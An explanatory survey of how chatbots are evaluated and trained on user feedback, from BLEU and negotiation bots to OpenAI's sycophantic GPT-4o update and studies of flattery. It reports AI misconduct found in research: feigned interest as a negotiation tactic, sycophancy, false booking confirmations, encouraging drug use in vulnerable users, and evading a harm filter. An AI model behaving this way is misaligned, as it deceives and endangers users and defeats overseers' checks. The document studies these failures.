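Researchers at first evaluated chatbots with metrics borrowed from translation and summarisation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) illustrates why this fails with a conversation in which one person suggests seeing a film. In the recorded reply, the other person declines and proposes something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but they share no words, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

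They then compared several metrics with human ratings of replies to Twitter messages and to technical questions about Ubuntu, an operating system. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the metric and the judges ranked the replies in the same order.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to two-word sequences | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, up to four-word sequences | 0.34 | 0.12 |
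| METEOR, which also accepts synonyms | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE, based on the longest shared sequence | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of average word meaning | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the judges against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Ubuntu, none of the metrics had a statistically significant correlation with the judges' ratings. Even the best correlation on Twitter depended partly on common words and punctuation, and fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when the researchers removed them. The overlap metrics also gave lower scores to replies that were at least six words longer or shorter than the recorded one, although the judges rated those replies about the same as the others.

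This weakens some of the evidence for the method of Li and colleagues, who used BLEU both to tune their systems and to evaluate them. They cited a 2015 study as showing that BLEU matches human judgement reasonably well on this task, but Liu and colleagues cite the same study as showing that ordinary BLEU does not correlate strongly with human judgement, even with several reference replies. The human judges' small preference for the method is therefore better evidence than its BLEU scores.

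### Negotiating for points

Some conversations have an outcome that a program can score exactly. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had pairs of people divide a few books, hats and balls by typing messages. Each person had a private point value for each item, with all the items together worth 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 of these conversations and trained a model to copy them.

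The copying model wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily. As with generic replies, part of the reason is that there are few ways to accept an offer and many ways to make a counter-offer. Any one acceptance is therefore often more probable than any one counter-offer, even when a counter-offer would earn more points.

Lewis and colleagues tried two ways to optimise the model for points. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the model negotiated with a fixed version of the copying model. The second was planning, which did not change the training. Before each message, the system wrote ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the candidate with the best average result. The table gives the model's average points, with its partner's in brackets. Failed negotiations count as zero.

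| Model | Against the copying model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5.4 (5.5) | 4.7 (5.8) | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 (4.2) | 4.3 (5.0) | 67.3% |
| Copying with planning | 7.3 (5.1) | 5.2 (5.4) | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 (4.2) | 4.6 (4.2) | 57.2% |

Over all negotiations with people, both models trained by reinforcement learning scored slightly lower than the copying model, and only the model that used planning alone scored higher. The paper concludes that models trained by reinforcement learning outperform copying, but this is true only of negotiations that ended in a deal. In those, the model that combined reinforcement learning with planning averaged 8.0 points and the copying model 6.2.

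The points were the true reward here, so the problem was the practice partner. This partner, the copying model, tended to give in when its opponent repeated the same demand, so reinforcement learning taught the other model to keep repeating demands. People often preferred to walk away with nothing. A simulated person can therefore be a misleading proxy even when the score is exact.

The messages also drifted away from human language when the researchers updated both models during practice. They therefore kept the partner fixed and added one likelihood update on human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates. The resulting messages were mostly fluent, but the model with both methods sometimes opened with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. Models also learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could concede it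 later. The human negotiators had generally been honest, so a model that only copied them would have been unlikely to do this.

### Laughter, sentiment and other cues

Casual conversation has no score, so in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) built rewards from how people responded. Their signals included positive sentiment, longer conversations and laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions, since good listeners do.

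The follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), used about 45,000 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. The researchers computed 30 possible rewards and kept those that were higher for replies with an upvote. Conversation length, a common measure of engagement, did not meet this criterion.

The researchers trained with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward that each possible next word would bring. The estimates are least reliable for words that are rare in the log, and picking the highest estimate favours words whose reward is overestimated, as in best-of-n. To reduce this problem, they added a KL penalty towards a pretrained language model. They also calculated each estimate several times with random parts of the network switched off, and used the lowest result.

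Without the penalty, the model asked a question on every turn and filled its 30-token limit with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, the replies were more readable and noticeably more cheerful. Eighty people then talked to the chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales, for a maximum of 35. The table's last column is an index of positive reactions in the users' messages, where zero is the average.

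| Model | Total rating | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no reinforcement learning | 16.0 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning, no protection | 8.7 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with both protections | 12.2 | 0.10 |
| The same, with a softer estimate of future reward | 11.3 | 0.25 |

Both protected versions drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model, so training raised the reward, but people rated them lower. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, because the log was small, the models learned to repeat the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. Diversity ratings fell more than any others, which supports this explanation.

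The researchers also trained a separate chatbot on each reward:

| Reward | Total rating | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Less repetition by the chatbot | 15.5 | 0.05 |
| Sharing words with the user's message | 14.6 | −0.18 |
| Users' upvotes and downvotes | 14.5 | −0.07 |
| Positive sentiment from the user | 14.4 | 0.05 |
| Laughter from the user | 14.3 | 0.01 |
| Questions from the chatbot | 14.1 | 0.09 |
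| Similar meaning to the user's message | 12.9 | −0.11 |
| Positive sentiment from the chatbot | 12.1 | 0.14 |

Cheerfulness was the most misleading goal, because the chatbot trained for it drew the most positive reactions of the eight but got the lowest rating. The most useful reward, for less repetition, didn't depend on the user's reaction. Even the chatbot trained with that reward scored no higher than the pretrained model, though the margins of error, about two points each way, are too wide to tell which was better.

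Jaques and colleagues conclude that cues such as sentiment work better than votes, because people rarely voted. In their 2019 experiment, with 90 raters, the chatbot trained on user sentiment scored 15.4 and the one trained on votes scored 13.0, which supports this conclusion. The 2020 results do not support it, because the chatbot trained on votes had a slightly higher total and the one trained on user sentiment led by only 0.07 points on the overall quality question.

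### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT has so many users that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are plentiful. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, after adding a reward based on these ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

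The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the training reward is a weighted average of the main reward and a predicted thumbs-up.

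| Reply | Main reward | Predicted thumbs-up | Total, 30% weight on thumbs | Total, 40% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

If the weight rose from 20% to 30%, the honest reply would still score higher than praise, so testing that change would reveal no problem. At 40%, praise would score higher, and reinforcement learning would then make praise more common.

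OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the model. The trial looked at thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, so it partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to produce. Translation researchers make the same mistake when they tune and judge a system with related metrics. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

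This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't compare versions trained with and without the thumbs reward, so the size of that reward's effect is unknown. In its first statement, quoted on the forum page *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Another developer ran into similar trouble. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes successive versions of a deployed chatbot. Models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up agreed well with the developer's main reward model about which versions were better. But they were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

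- Users often rated the final answer and skipped the clarifying questions before it, so the thumbs model favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the model learned to reward flattery.
- The share of positive ratings differed greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict ratings by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
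- The predictions depended too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply.

A score that ranks whole versions correctly can still be a bad training target, because training can exploit patterns that didn't affect the ranking.

### Targeting the users who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers push this kind of training further. They used simulated users because an experiment on real ones would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, talk to these users, trained it on the positive or negative ratings it received, and repeated the process.

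The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In conversations modelled on therapy, it encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because they gave bad ratings to error messages and couldn't see what the tool had done. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

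In a second version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and treated nearly everyone else properly. To see why such a small group matters, suppose that 2% of users rate encouragement 0.9 and honest advice 0.3, while everyone else gives the opposite ratings.

| Model's behaviour | Average rating |
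|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.312 |
| Gives everyone honest advice | 0.888 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 0.900 |

Targeting these users raises the average rating by only 0.012, which a developer could easily overlook. But it raises the rating by 0.6 in each conversation with one of them, and if the model can tell users apart, ratings in other conversations don't fall.

Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the change. With 2% of users open to manipulation, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

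Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This filtering often helped. In the booking experiment it stopped the false confirmations, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The filter didn't flag these conversations as harmful, so they stayed in the training data.

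The experiments show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. Prompts specified what the simulated users should reward. The descriptions of the vulnerable users also hinted that they were gullible or dependent, though Williams and colleagues report that the targeting appeared even without this hint. A real chatbot would have to infer vulnerability from what people write, and a memory of past conversations could make that easier.

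### Flattery, enjoyment and long-term effects

The best recent experiment suggests that users don't want more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some discussed the task with an ordinary chatbot, and the rest used a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic.

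The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument when the argument supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Its advice was slanted but contained useful facts and counterarguments, and it made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

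Extra sycophancy reduced this benefit, though it didn't leave people further apart than when they decided alone. People also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current chatbots may already be about as flattering as users want.

This is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4o update, which did well in user trials. The results may differ because the experiment asked people how useful the advice had been, straight after a decision with money at stake, while a thumbs-up may show only that the user enjoyed the moment. The tasks also had little in common with the personal conversations that worry critics most. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, describes reports of people whose fears grew into delusions while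 a chatbot kept affirming them. It argues that when human labels reward affirmation, models learn to equate emotional support with agreement. The reports are worrying, but they don't show how often this happens.

There is some evidence of milder effects on ordinary users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that sycophantic chatbots affected how people felt about talking to other people. The effects were small for each person but appeared even in the median user, so they could add up across hundreds of millions of people. A thumbs-up on a single reply can't capture this change, because it happens later, in conversations with somebody else.

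Some users value a supportive chatbot. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 10% of the online discussions were positive about ChatGPT's sycophancy or related behaviour. People who post about sycophancy aren't typical users, so the percentage means little on its own. One commenter defended the behaviour as a legitimate therapeutic technique, while others reported serious harm, including a user who had become convinced that a project would succeed. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people consistently associate sycophancy with empathy. A developer who penalises everything that sounds supportive could therefore make a chatbot colder without making it more honest.

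### Feedback combined with other evidence

Despite these problems, user feedback has advantages. It costs developers almost nothing, and it comes from people with needs of their own rather than from paid annotators judging someone else's conversation. It can also show how preferences differ. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post about the update, points out that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users. But a model that adapts to each user also has the information it needs to target some of them. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators share.

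User feedback has worked well for comparing versions of a model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict how often users would give a reply a "love" reaction. Across ten versions of a deployed chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in love reactions that followed. The paper recommends blocking any version that would lower the rate of love reactions. This is sensible, because a fall in approval usually means something has gone wrong. A rise is weaker evidence of improvement, and the sycophantic GPT-4o would probably have passed such a check.

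Combining signals is the most practical correction so far. After direct training failed, *CharacterFlywheel* kept the feedback predictions as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. Ranking a limited number of candidates gives a model fewer chances to exploit a flaw in the scores than reinforcement learning does. But GPT-4o's training also combined signals, and OpenAI thinks the mixture failed when the main signal lost influence. Developers therefore have to recheck the balance whenever they add a reward.

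Expert review has less evidence behind it, but that evidence looks promising. Testers who felt that something was off gave the only warning in OpenAI's process before the release. They hadn't identified sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

Delayed ratings come closest to measuring long-term benefit, but they have achieved the least. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that slow signals such as retention (whether people keep using the chatbot) are much harder to model than love reactions. Retention is also ambiguous, because people may return to a chatbot that helps them or to one they have come to depend on. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding a model over conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to show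 the effect of rewarding longer conversations. A developer could ask people a month later whether a chatbot's advice had helped. Their answers would be closer to the true reward, but each would cover dozens or hundreds of replies, and the developer would still have to work out which replies had helped.
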